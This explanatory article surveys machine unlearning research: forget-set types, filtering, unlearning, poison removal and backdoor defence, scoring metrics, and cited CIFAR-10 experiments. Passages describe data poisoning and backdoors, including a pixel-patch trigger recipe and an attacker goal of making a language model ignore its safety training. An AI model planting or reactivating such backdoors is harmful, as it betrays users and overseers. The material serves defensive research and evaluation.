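# Testing data removal: random samples, coherent groups and planted content

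## What are removal methods asked to remove, and how is success scored?

Data removal is the attempt to rid a machine-learning model of the effect of some of its training data. Developers may need it because the European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, because copyright holders object to the use of their work, or because attackers have slipped altered files into the web pages from which training data is collected. Deleting the files is easy, but by then training has adjusted millions of numbers inside the model, called parameters. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that nobody can delete a single example from those parameters the way they would delete a row from a database.

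A developer who has trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, may need to remove 500 of them, or 1% of the data. It matters a great deal whether those 500 are a random sample, every picture of one subject, or pictures that an attacker altered before the developer downloaded them.

The examples whose effect the developer wants gone form the *forget set*, here 500 images. The other 49,500 form the *retain set*. The obvious remedy is to discard the model and train a new one, the *retrained reference*, from scratch on the retain set alone. This takes a lot of compute, but the forget set cannot have shaped the new model, so researchers use it as the standard for judging methods that need less.

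### The kinds of target

A *random target* is a forget set drawn uniformly from the training data. It is easy to build and works with any dataset. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) complain that tests of image classifiers have relied heavily on it.

A *coherent group* is a forget set whose examples share something, such as a class, source, topic or visible feature. The simplest is a whole class, for example every dog. According to *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (2023), most earlier experiments removed whole classes, which may reveal little about real requests. The paper instead offers two face datasets in which the model estimates a person's age or judges a facial attribute, so the person to forget is not one of the model's possible answers. A classifier retrained without any dogs cannot learn the label "dog", but an age estimator retrained without one woman's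 photographs will still estimate her age, probably rather well.

*Planted content* is data that somebody inserted or altered on purpose. Planting it to make the trained model misbehave is called *poisoning*. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, used a standard method in which 0.3% of an image's pixels are turned white in the bottom right corner (about three pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture) and the image is relabelled as class zero. A model trained on enough of these images classifies ordinary photographs normally but assigns almost any image with the white patch to class zero. Planting is not always hostile. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, survey schemes in which people hide a backdoor in their own data before giving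 it to a company. If the company later promises to delete the data, those people can check whether the trigger still works.

Evaluators have added a target that no user or attacker is likely to request, the *optimised forget set*. Fan and colleagues search for it with two nested procedures. The inner one unlearns the current selection of images, and the outer one shifts the selection towards images that the model still labels correctly afterwards. This cycle usually repeats for at most 20 rounds. With a forget set of 1% of CIFAR-10, the retrained reference mislabelled 5.85% of a random set, or about 29 images in 500, and none of the optimised one. The optimised images are "hard" in the sense that deleting them does not change the model's answers, because it can learn everything it needs to label them from the retain set. This does not imply that a method that uses little compute will have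 trouble matching the reference on them.

### The families of method

Four research communities work on removal, and they differ mainly in when they act and in what they have in hand.

In *filtering*, the developer runs a rule or a classifier over the raw data before training and drops whatever it marks as unwanted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most of the leading AI laboratories include basic filtering in their safety work, because removing a capability once a model has acquired it is extremely hard. Filtering depends on accurate labels, though. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material with a precision of 44%. It removed over 8% of the training data, and more than half of what it removed was harmless. Filtering also can't meet a demand that arrives after training. *Pristine Models* (2026) favours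 intervening early but concedes that later removal remains necessary, because new restrictions may emerge once the model exists.

*Unlearning* happens after training, and the developer has an exact list of what to forget. Nearly all practical methods are forms of *approximate unlearning*, which edits the trained model to resemble the retrained reference, using much less compute than retraining. A typical example is SCRUB, which Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues introduced in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023). It starts from a copy of the original model. One pass over the forget set pushes the copy's outputs away from the original's. A pass over the retain set then pulls the outputs back together and trains the copy on the correct labels. The passes alternate, with extra training on the retain set at the end to repair damage. Other methods train only on the retain set and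 rely on the model forgetting the rest when it is no longer trained on it.

*Poison removal* also acts after training, but the list of poisoned examples is often incomplete. Goel and colleagues describe a developer who cannot inspect all of a web-scale dataset and audits a random portion of it. If the audit finds 50 of the 500 altered images, the *identified fraction* is 10%. The other 450 stay in the retain set, so a model retrained on that set still learns from them and is not a suitable reference. The proper reference is a model trained without any of the 500, which the developer cannot build.

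*Backdoor defence* often starts without a list of what to remove. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defences and found that nearly 60% act on a finished model and 33% act during training. Defences that act only before training, or that combine stages, are rare. The typical defender has therefore downloaded a model and suspects it has a backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes one such defender, who has the model's parameters and knows roughly what the attacker wants, such as getting a language model to ignore its safety training. Abad and colleagues add that researchers normally assume defenders also have a small set of clean, trusted examples.

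These families overlap. A backdoor defence that cleans the dataset is a filter, and poison removal with a complete list of the poisoned examples is unlearning.

### The scores

The most natural score is *accuracy on the forget set*, the share of the 500 images that the model labels correctly. It is also the easiest to misread, because the right value depends on what is being removed. According to *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025), the retrained reference should fail on the forget set if it is an entire class, but do about as well as before if it is a random sample. If the set consists of images that the original model got wrong, the reference's accuracy can't be predicted. Kurmanji and colleagues add that the right value also depends on the purpose. A developer removing biased labels wants the model never to reproduce them, so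 more errors are better. For a privacy request, the model should make exactly as many errors as the reference, because doing conspicuously badly on one person's photographs would reveal that they were deleted.

A *membership inference attack* predicts from a model's outputs whether an example was in the training data. A simple version labels an example a member if its loss, a measure of how far the model's prediction falls from the right answer, is below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. Researchers therefore often report the *true positive rate at 1% false positives*, which is the share of members the attack finds when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members. After perfect removal, the forgotten examples look like any other non-members, so the attack should flag only 1% of them.

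Fan and colleagues report a different measure from such tests, the share of the forget set that the attack classifies as absent from training. For the retrained reference on random images, it was 12.89%. The attack therefore misclassified about 87% of the images as training data, even though the model had never seen them. A raw membership score means little without the reference's score for comparison. Passing the attack can also be misleading. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most methods did well on the standard attack, but a more sensitive test detected traces of planted noise in the same models.

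For backdoors, the usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a tester stamps the white patch on 1,000 new photographs from the other nine classes and the model assigns 900 of them to class zero, the rate is 90%. A low rate does not prove that the model works again, since a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes would score about 10%. Goel and colleagues therefore also count how many of the affected inputs the model now labels correctly, which they call *corrected accuracy*.

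Finally there is *accuracy on everything else*, measured on the retain set and on fresh test images. Backdoor researchers call it clean accuracy, unlearning researchers utility. Without it the whole exercise is trivial, because a model with scrambled parameters has forgotten the 500 images along with everything it ever learned. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe a competition that built this into a single formula. Nearly 1,200 teams received a model that guesses age from faces, together with deletion requests from some of the people pictured. The organisers scored each entry as

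forgetting quality × (retain accuracy ÷ reference's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy ÷ reference's test accuracy).

To measure forgetting quality, the organizers trained many models with different random seeds, because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. They then measured, for each face, how well an attacker could tell the unlearned models' outputs from those of the retrained models. An entry that forgot perfectly but halved test accuracy would lose half its score. Entries also had to finish in about a fifth of the time retraining takes.

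### Removing influence and removing behaviour

These scores reflect two different goals. One is to remove the *influence* of particular examples, so that the model is as if it had never been trained on them. The other is to remove a *behaviour*, whichever examples taught it.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes removing the influence of data from removing a behaviour. Let A(D) be the model that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D, and let S be the forget set. Removing influence means producing a model indistinguishable from A(D ∖ S), the retrained reference. Let S<sub>full</sub> be every training example that exhibits the behaviour, whether or not it is in S. Removing the behaviour means matching A(D ∖ S<sub>full</sub>). The two goals are the same if S = S<sub>full</sub>, but can differ completely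 if S leaves out some of those examples.

Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Triantafillou and colleagues use it for the removal of behaviour and call the removal of influence "untraining". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want "machine unlearning" to mean only the removal of influence, with words like "suppression" or "editing" for the rest. Both groups agree that the field has conflated separate problems.

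The reference mislabels only about 29 of the 500 randomly sampled images, so a method that makes the model mislabel all 500 has badly missed the goal of removing influence. If the developer instead adds a rule that blocks any answer about those 500 files, the visible behaviour disappears but the parameters stay the same. Yoon and colleagues make the same point with a language model trained on somebody else's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The model may refuse every question in that dataset and still keep the reasoning skill it gained from the solutions.

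With the altered images, a method can meet either goal without meeting the other. Suppose the developer finds 100 of the 500 and retrains without them. This removes the influence of those 100 exactly and provably, but the model still learns about the white patch from the other 400. A defence with no list might instead bring the attack success rate close to zero, which meets the behavioural goal, at least when tested. But *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a very low rate need not mean the planted features have left the model, and that an attacker may be able to reactivate them.

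Deleting every picture of a subject may still not achieve what the requester wanted. Suppose a developer deletes all pictures of one person from the training data of a face recogniser, a model that decides whether two photographs show the same individual, and then retrains it. The list of pictures was complete, so both of the formal goals above are met. The model can still recognise the person, as Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues explain in *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026), because a good face recogniser works on people it never saw in training. If the request was "stop recognising me", deletion cannot satisfy it, and the developer has to deliberately alter the model so that it fails on that face. Bogen and colleagues similarly observe that removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image generator's training data does not guarantee that the model can no longer draw something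 like him.

Some researchers would deny that retraining removes even the influence of deleted data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, left near-copies of a deleted image in the training data and found that the deleted image's effect could persist after retraining from scratch. They count this as a failure of unlearning, but it is a success under the usual definition, because the near-copies were not among the data to be removed. They seem to be asking for the other goal, which is to remove whatever the model learned from the image and its near-copies together.

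The goal also determines which scores are informative. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a membership attack may detect none of the listed examples even though the model keeps everything it learned from unlisted examples of the same kind, so passing the attack is no evidence that a dangerous behaviour is gone. An attack success rate can miss data that remains in the model without causing misbehaviour. Pawelczyk and colleagues planted random noise too faint to see, which left a measurable trace in the model but had no significant effect on its test performance, so there was no misbehaviour to count.

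## Why does removing a random sample change a model so little?

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the reference model was retrained without 500 randomly chosen images but still labelled about 471 of them correctly, because it had learned most of what it needed from thousands of similar images. The effect of a removal depends on how much the model relied on each removed example and how many similar examples were removed with it.

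### Self-influence and cross-influence

The *memorisation score* of a training example x measures how far the model relies on x itself. Vitaly Feldman proposed it in 2020. With A(D) again standing for the model that training produces from a dataset D, the score is

mem(x) = Pr[A(D) labels x correctly] − Pr[A(D ∖ {x}) labels x correctly],

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose that 99% of training runs get an ordinary photograph of a dog right when it is in the training data, and 97% get it right when it isn't. Its score is 0.02. For a dog in a lobster costume the figures might be 95% and 15%, which gives 0.80.

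The memorisation score describes the removal of one example. To predict what happens when a whole set S goes, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, use a linear approximation:

output on x after removing S ≈ output on x before − Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> β<sub>i</sub>(x).

Here β<sub>i</sub>(x) is the influence of training example i on the model's output on x. The output is the *margin*, roughly how far the model's score for the right class exceeds its scores for the others. The influence estimates come from training 20,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, then using regression to work out how much including each image raised or lowered the output on x.

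If x is itself in the forget set, the sum splits in two:

fall in output on x ≈ β<sub>x</sub>(x) + Σ<sub>i∈S, i≠x</sub> β<sub>i</sub>(x).

The first term is x's *self-influence*, which is the memorisation score measured on the margin instead of on right and wrong answers. The second is *cross-influence*, the total contribution of the other removed examples. Georgiev and colleagues found that an image's largest single influence is usually its own, but an image can have many neighbours, and each one removed contributes to the cross-influence.

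In an invented example, a training set of 50,000 images contains an image x with a self-influence of 0.05 and 99 near-duplicates of x, each with an influence of 0.02 on x. No other image affects x. A random forget set of 500 images that includes x will contain, on average, about one of the near-duplicates (499 × 99 ÷ 49,999 ≈ 0.99).

| Images removed | Fall due to x itself | Fall due to near-duplicates | Total fall |
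|---|---|---|---|
| x alone | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Random 500, including x | 0.05 | about 0.02 | about 0.07 |
| Random 25,000, including x | 0.05 | about 0.99 | about 1.04 |
| The cluster of 100 | 0.05 | 1.98 | 2.03 |

If the margin on x starts at 2, the model still labels x correctly with room to spare after losing the random 500 images, but it is close to mislabeling x after losing the cluster. The cluster is a fifth of the size of the random set but has 29 times the effect. Even removing a random half of the dataset changes the margin on x only about half as much as removing the cluster's 100 images.

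A random forget set containing a fraction p of the data contains, on average, the same fraction of x's neighbours, and p is usually small. A coherent group can contain all of x's neighbours. A random draw is also unlikely to include most of a cluster. In the example, fewer than one draw in 200 would include five or more of the near-duplicates.

If the image of the dog in the lobster costume has a self-influence of 1.5 and no neighbours, however, removing it lowers its margin by 1.5 whether or not the rest of the forget set is random. A random sample will contain a few such images, and these are mostly the ones the retrained reference gets wrong. The effect of removal therefore depends on more than the kind of target, and later experiments vary memorisation and overlap with the retain set directly. Poisoned examples can also shift a model further than random ones.

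### Testing whether the neighbours matter

Georgiev and colleagues tested how much cross-influence matters in real CIFAR-10 models. They predicted the retrained reference model's outputs twice, once using all the influences and once using only the self-influences, and compared each set of predictions with the actual outputs.

They measure closeness with the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. To score an unlearning method, they train 100 reference models without the forget set and produce 100 unlearned models. For each image, they record every model's margin and sort each group's margins into a histogram with 20 bins. They then compute the KL divergence between the two histograms, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Zero means the unlearned models' margins on that image are distributed like the reference models'. The way they fill empty bins caps the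 score at about 12. They compute the score for images in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set of unseen images, and usually report the 95th percentile because a good average can obscure a few bad failures. Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues later built a benchmark suite around the same score in *Data-Unlearn-Bench*.

Dropping the cross-influences made no difference to the predictions for a random forget set, but it made them worse for a non-random one, especially on the images that were already hardest to predict. Scaling all the self-influences by a common factor didn't correct this. These results are what we would expect from the worked example. Two random images usually have nothing to do with each other, so a developer can learn nearly everything about a random removal from the memorisation scores alone, but much less about the removal of a group whose members support one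 another.

### Groups can have more effect than the sum of their members

The worked example makes the generous assumption that each near-duplicate is worth 0.02 however many of the others remain. In practice, removing one of 100 nearly identical images may do almost nothing, because 99 remain, while removing the last few could do a lot. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, checked how inaccurate this makes the approximation.

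*Influence functions* estimate how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. They calculate the effect of giving the example very slightly less weight in training, then extrapolate in a straight line to removing it altogether. For most quantities, the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Koh and colleagues compared these estimates with the real effects of removal. They trained logistic regression models, a simple kind of classifier, on five datasets that included hospital records, spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained without each group. Some groups were random, but most consisted of examples that shared a feature, a class or a cluster, or that all pushed the model's answer on one test example the same way.

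The estimates were mostly too small, often by a wide margin, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. The groups were still in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match. The estimates are therefore good enough to find the group that matters most, but not to predict how much removing it will change the model. A group's size alone is also a poor guide to its effect. In a separate dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the estimated influence of a worker's examples had no correlation with how many that worker had contributed.

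The reason for the underestimates also explains why random groups cause less trouble. Let H be the curvature of the training loss (its matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian), which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. Let g be the sum of the removed examples' gradients, which measures how strongly those examples were pulling on the parameters. The influence estimate of the parameter change is H<sup>−1</sup>g. A better estimate, the *Newton step*, is H<sub>R</sub><sup>−1</sup>g, where H<sub>R</sub> is the curvature of the loss on the retain set alone. The influence estimate accounts for the removal of the group's gradients, but not for the removal of its contribution to the curvature.

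A random 1% of the data supplies about 1% of the curvature in every direction, so the influence estimate is hardly affected by ignoring the curvature lost when that data is removed. A coherent group may supply half of the curvature in the direction its members share, and the Newton step in that direction is then twice the influence estimate. Koh and colleagues found that the Newton step predicted the real effects well on most of their data, but *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) points out that it takes a lot of computation, because every new forget set requires inverting a new matrix. Unlike the influence estimate, the Newton step is also not a sum over individual examples.

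*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) adds a correction for dependencies among the removed examples and compares random groups with coherent ones drawn from a single class. In logistic regression models of handwritten digits, the correction raised the correlation between estimated and true effects by at least 15% for coherent groups, even small ones. Itaided estimates for random groups substantially only when the groups were very large, typically more than 36% of the training data.

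In a neural network with two hidden layers, both the plain and the corrected estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the true effects, whether the groups were random or coherent. Koh's high correlations are therefore evidence about logistic regression and may not hold for larger models. The influences that Georgiev and colleagues used do work in neural networks, but computing them took thousands of retraining runs.

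### Does accuracy on random subsets carry over?

Researchers who study *data attribution*, the prediction of how a model would change if its training data changed, usually validate their methods on random subsets. The standard test is the *linear datamodeling score*. They drop a random fraction of the training data many times, retrain each time, and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. *MAGIC* (2025) reports near-perfect predictions when data are dropped at random. This doesn't establish whether such a method would do as well on a chosen group, since random subsets seldom remove a whole cluster.

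*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a small example in which adding up individual scores gives the wrong prediction. Four groups of training data form two pairs, and the model succeeds only if it has at least one group from each pair. By symmetry, every group gets the same individual score, so the summed scores predict one half for any two groups. But four of the six possible choices of two groups succeed completely, and the other two fail completely. A developer would need to know that the members of a pair are substitutes for each other before deleting both, and the individual scores don't contain that information.

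For convex models such as logistic regression, where training has a single best solution, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how much worse a chosen set can be. They assumed random Gaussian inputs and a large dataset. With n training examples, d parameters and k removals, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the error of the Newton step grows as

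- kd/n² on average over random forget sets;
- (k² + kd)/n² for the worst possible forget set.

Once k is much larger than d, doubling the number of removals doubles the average error but quadruples the worst-case error. A method that looks accurate on random subsets can therefore be much less accurate on a subset chosen deliberately.

In one case from the same analysis, random sets are the stricter test. *Rescaled Influence Functions* proposes a compromise that takes less computation, adding up a separate Newton step for each removed example. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that this is nearly as accurate as the full Newton step on worst-case sets, but that large random sets require multiplying the estimate by n/(n − k) to correct for the curvature lost when the dataset shrinks. If a tenth of the data is removed, the factor is 1.11. On worst-case sets, the Newton step's error is at least as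 large as the error from omitting this factor, so the omission isn't noticeable. Worst-case sets are still harder to predict in absolute terms.

The evidence from neural networks is more encouraging. Georgiev and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear predictors fitted on random subsets remained accurate on non-random ones. Their unlearning method, *datamodel matching*, relies on this accuracy. It predicts what a model retrained without the forgotten images would output on each of those images and on a sample of retained ones, then trains the existing model to match. The results came close to full retraining for coherent groups as well as random ones, with a small fraction of the compute, not counting the thousands of models trained in advance.

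Accuracy on random subsets still did not fully predict unlearning quality. When Georgiev and colleagues increased the number of models used to estimate the influences from 1,000 to 40,000, the linear datamodeling score kept rising but the unlearning score levelled off. They suspect this is because the linear datamodeling score measures accuracy on random subsets, while unlearning mostly requires predictions about small, non-random ones. That seems plausible, though they did not test it separately.

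### The do-nothing baseline

When removing a random sample changes a model so little, the original model is already close to the reference, so a developer could return it untouched and do rather well. Georgiev and colleagues included this *do-nothing baseline* in their comparisons and found that earlier methods often performed worse overall.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that explains why the baseline is hard to beat on random targets. The retrained reference was not trained on the randomly removed images, and they come from the same source as the test set, so its accuracy on them should match its test accuracy. The probability that the two accuracies differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2mε²), where m is the number of removed images. For 500 images and a difference of ten percentage points, this is less than one in 10,000.

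When the target is a random sample, leaving the model unchanged therefore produces an error of about the gap between the original model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Suppose it labels every training image correctly and 94% of new ones. The untouched model misses the correct forget-set accuracy by six points and is almost exactly right on everything else. A method that makes the model fail on all 500 images misses by 94 points. When the target is a whole class, the reference model gets every image wrong, so a model that fails on all of them matches it, and the untouched model could be off by as much as 100 points. Doing nothing scores well on random targets because average accuracy barely needs to change, but individual images the model has memorized, such as the dog in the lobster costume, remain memorized.

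Many unlearning methods do worse because the developer can't tell when to stop them. Gradient ascent, for example, runs training in reverse on the forget set to raise the model's loss on those images. The loss should rise only to the level it would have in the reference, but the developer doesn't have the reference, and the right level differs from image to image. Georgiev and colleagues call this the *missing targets* problem. They tracked individual images while SCRUB ran and saw many reach the right level and then overshoot it.

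Overshooting does more damage when the forgotten images form a coherent group. Georgiev and colleagues built such groups, such as dogs facing the same way, by finding the main patterns in the table of influences between all pairs of training images. They then measured the model's accuracy under each method, using the setting that best matched the reference on the forget set.

| Forget set (CIFAR-10) | Retrained reference | Gradient ascent | SCRUB |
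|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random images | 88.51% | 88.48% | 88.36% |
| 100 images, strongest pattern | 88.51% | 88.07% | 81.99% |
| 100 images, second pattern | 88.43% | 88.30% | 81.62% |
| 500 images, both extremes of second pattern | 88.46% | 10.92% | 85.36% |

SCRUB and gradient ascent both look harmless when they remove the random images. When SCRUB removes coherent groups of the same size, the model's accuracy falls by more than six points. When gradient ascent removes the largest group, accuracy falls to little better than guessing among ten classes. These losses are probably larger than a careful developer would allow, because the settings were chosen only for their forget-set score. But a test that used only the 100 random images would not have revealed them.

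Mavrothalassitis and colleagues use a toy example to show how the damage arises. A classifier must separate 14 points, four of which sit at the same spot, and a developer wants to forget two of those four. Retraining keeps the other two, and the boundary between the classes stays where it was, with 11 of the 12 remaining points on the right side. A method that combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set moves the boundary and gets the two retained points there wrong. The two points being forgotten cancel the two being kept, so the method behaves as if the spot were empty. Doing nothing would have been better, since the original boundary was already right. They also prove that, in some logistic regression problems where the forget and retain sets overlap heavily, this kind of method moves away from the reference from its first step.

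Random targets can make such methods look better than they are. When Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used gradient ascent to forget just ten random images, some runs seemed to succeed without breaking the model. But to get that result in practice, a developer would have to pick the right learning rate and stop at the right moment, without a reference to show when that was.

A chosen forget set can be even easier to unlearn than a random one if it favours redundant examples, as Fan and colleagues' optimised forget sets did. *When unlearning is free* (2025) describes removing the 100 images that seemed least influential from a training set of 500 CIFAR-10 images. The retrained model labelled the removed images almost perfectly, and did better on them than on 100 removed at random. The do-nothing baseline is strong whenever the retain set can replace what was removed, which most often happens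 because the forget set was sampled at random.

In some datasets, nearly every example is replaceable. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains so many near-duplicates that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues could hardly tell untouched models from ones retrained without 10% of the training data. The 95th-percentile KLoM was 1.79 on the forgotten digits, only slightly higher than the 1.65 on the retained ones. Any method that makes tiny changes will therefore appear to succeed on MNIST. As a check on any unlearning experiment, the researchers recommend measuring how far the untouched model is from the reference, on both the forget set and other data.

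## Do unlearning methods rank the same when the data to forget are chosen, not random?

Unlearning methods rank differently when the data to forget are chosen rather than random. Fan and colleagues tested nine methods on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and on an optimised tenth, and the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. The method that came closest to the retrained reference on random images dropped to sixth place on the optimised ones, and the method that came last rose to second. Five of the nine methods did better on the optimised set, so random images are not simply an easier test. Whether a method does better or worse on the optimised set depends on how it changes the model.

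### What the methods do to the weights

In these experiments the methods adjusted the model's parameters, or weights, over 10 passes of training, compared with 182 for the reference.

*Fine-tuning* continues ordinary training on the retain set alone. A variant called *CF-k* trains only the last k layers and freezes the rest, and another, *EU-k*, does the same after resetting those k layers to random values. Fan and colleagues set k to 1, so CF-k could change only the final layer, which turns features into a label. *L1-sparse* unlearning fine-tunes the whole network with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero in the hope of removing details about individual images.

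*Gradient ascent*, also called NegGrad, often ruins the model. *NegGrad+* tries to prevent this by minimising

β × (loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) × (loss on the forget set),

with β usually close to 1. SCRUB balances the two sets in a similar way but uses *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. *Influence unlearning* replaces most of this training with a single calculated step, based on the influence estimates described in the previous section.

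*Relabelling* methods train the model on wrong labels for the images it should forget. *Random labelling* gives each of these images a random label. *SalUn*, short for saliency unlearning, does the same but changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set. Of two older methods, *boundary shrinking* uses the nearest wrong class as the label, and *boundary expanding* uses an extra class added for the purpose. The reference was never trained on these images with any label, so a relabelled model can end up further from it than the original model was.

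### Searching for images that survive deletion

The search for an optimised forget set of m images works as follows.

1. Give every training image i a weight w<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to m. A high weight means that the image is a strong candidate for the forget set.
2. Unlearn the current candidates. Ten passes of training lower the loss on images with low weights and raise it on images with high weights.
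3. Measure the loss ℓ<sub>i</sub> of each image under the resulting model. Replace w<sub>i</sub> with w<sub>i</sub> − α(ℓ<sub>i</sub> + 2γw<sub>i</sub>), where α and γ are small constants, then shift all the weights so that they again lie between 0 and 1 and add up to m.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then select the m images with the highest weights.

The third step minimises Σw<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub> + γΣw<sub>i</sub>², the total loss on the candidates plus a term that stabilises the search. Changing one weight also changes the unlearned model, and with it every other image's loss, but tracking that effect would take a great deal of computation. Fan and colleagues avoid this by using only the sign of each gradient in step 2, since a tiny change in w<sub>i</sub> almost never flips a sign. The third step then shifts weight from the other images to those that the model still labels confidently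 after unlearning.

They also ran the search in reverse, to find images with a high loss after unlearning. The table gives each method's average distance from the reference, in percentage points, over four scores: error on the forget set, the share of the forget set that a membership attack classifies as unseen, retain accuracy and test accuracy.

| Method | Random 10% (reference mislabels 5%) | Optimised 10% (reference mislabels none) | Reverse search, 10% (reference mislabels 43%) |
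|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.37 | 9.10 |
| EU-k | 4.04 | 3.28 | 21.90 |
| CF-k | 4.36 | 0.08 | 27.24 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 | not reported |
| L1-sparse | 2.31 | 1.72 | 10.48 |
| Random labelling | 4.38 | 24.88 | 11.40 |
| Boundary expanding | 4.28 | 34.70 | 17.77 |
| Boundary shrinking | 6.84 | 37.22 | 16.94 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 | 11.94 |

CF-k's near-perfect result of 0.08 is not evidence that it removes anything. After CF-k, the model mislabels 0.02% of the random images, none of the optimised ones and 0.10% of those from the reverse search, so it behaves much like the untouched model. This matches the reference on the optimised images, which the reference also labels correctly, but is badly wrong on the images from the reverse search, where CF-k ranks last. SCRUB rises from last to second for a different reason. Some of its runs on random sets failed badly, and its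 test accuracy there averaged 83% with a standard deviation of 18 points, compared with 0.3 points on the optimised set.

SalUn's average gap rose from 1.89 to 24.51 almost entirely because of the membership attack. The attack classified 96% of the optimised images as unseen, against none for the reference, yet the SalUn model still labelled 99% of them correctly. Relabelling had probably lowered the model's confidence in answers it still got right. If we average only the three accuracy scores, SalUn's gap falls from 1.4 on random images to 0.5 on optimised ones. Fan and colleagues call the high attack score a false sense of effectiveness, and comparing it with the reference's score would show that something unusual had happened to those images. The two boundary methods did more visible harm, with test accuracy falling to about 75% for boundary expanding and 72% for boundary shrinking, compared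 with 95% for the reference.

The same split between relabelling and the other methods appears in other networks and datasets, though its size varies. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, CF-k's gap fell from 18.4 to 0.3 and SalUn's rose from 8.9 to 35.4. On Tiny ImageNet, SalUn's rose only from 11.1 to 16.8. Results also depend on the size of the forget set. When it was 1% of CIFAR-10, fine-tuning and L1-sparse did slightly worse on the optimised images than on random ones.

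The images that the search selects are mostly redundant. A model trained on everything except the optimised set reached about the same test accuracy as models trained on subsets picked by methods designed to shrink datasets. The search could even find a set containing 34% of CIFAR-10 that the reference model labelled without error. In a dataset of celebrity faces where the task was to recognise blond hair, it picked many images of blond women, which are common in the data and easy to learn.

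Fan and colleagues also tested coherent groups, deleting 90% of the images in 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The reference mislabelled 73% of the deleted images when the classes were random, but 46% when the search had chosen them. On the chosen classes, random labelling produced an error of almost 100% and cut test accuracy from 67% to 44%. Fine-tuning stayed within 3.4 points of the reference on average.

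### Entanglement

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, selected forget sets by two properties that are easier to interpret than the output of a search. One is memorisation, measured with the score from the previous section. The other is *entanglement*, the overlap between the forget set and the retain set in the model's internal representation. They take the *embedding* φ of each image, which is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and define

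entanglement = (V<sub>R</sub> + V<sub>S</sub>) ÷ ½(‖μ<sub>R</sub> − μ‖² + ‖μ<sub>S</sub> − μ‖²).

V<sub>R</sub> is the average squared distance of the retain set's embeddings from their own centre μ<sub>R</sub>, V<sub>S</sub> is the same quantity for the forget set, and μ is the centre of all the training data. The score is low when the two sets form tight clusters that lie far apart, and high when they are spread out and have nearly the same centre.

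The formula provides no method for building a set with a given score, so the researchers sorted the training images by their distance from μ. The 3,000 farthest became the low-entanglement set, and groups of 3,000 from further down the list became the medium and high ones. On CIFAR-10 the average scores were 310 for the low set, 1,077 for the medium and 1,612 for the high. For memorisation, they made three sets of 3,000 images, with the lowest scores, the scores nearest to 0.5 and the highest scores.

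They scored each method with a *tug-of-war* formula,

(1 − forget-set difference) × (1 − retain-set difference) × (1 − test-set difference),

where each difference is the absolute gap between the unlearned model's accuracy and the reference's. On the most memorised images, for example, the SalUn model labelled 32.3% of the forget set correctly and the reference 23.4%. Retain accuracy differed by 0.4 points and test accuracy by 2.3, so the score was 0.911 × 0.996 × 0.977 ≈ 0.886. A perfect match scores 1. The researchers tuned every method separately for every forget set, so these are close to the best results each could give. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

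| Method | Entanglement: low | medium | high | Memorisation: low | medium | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| L1-sparse | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.816 | 0.629 |
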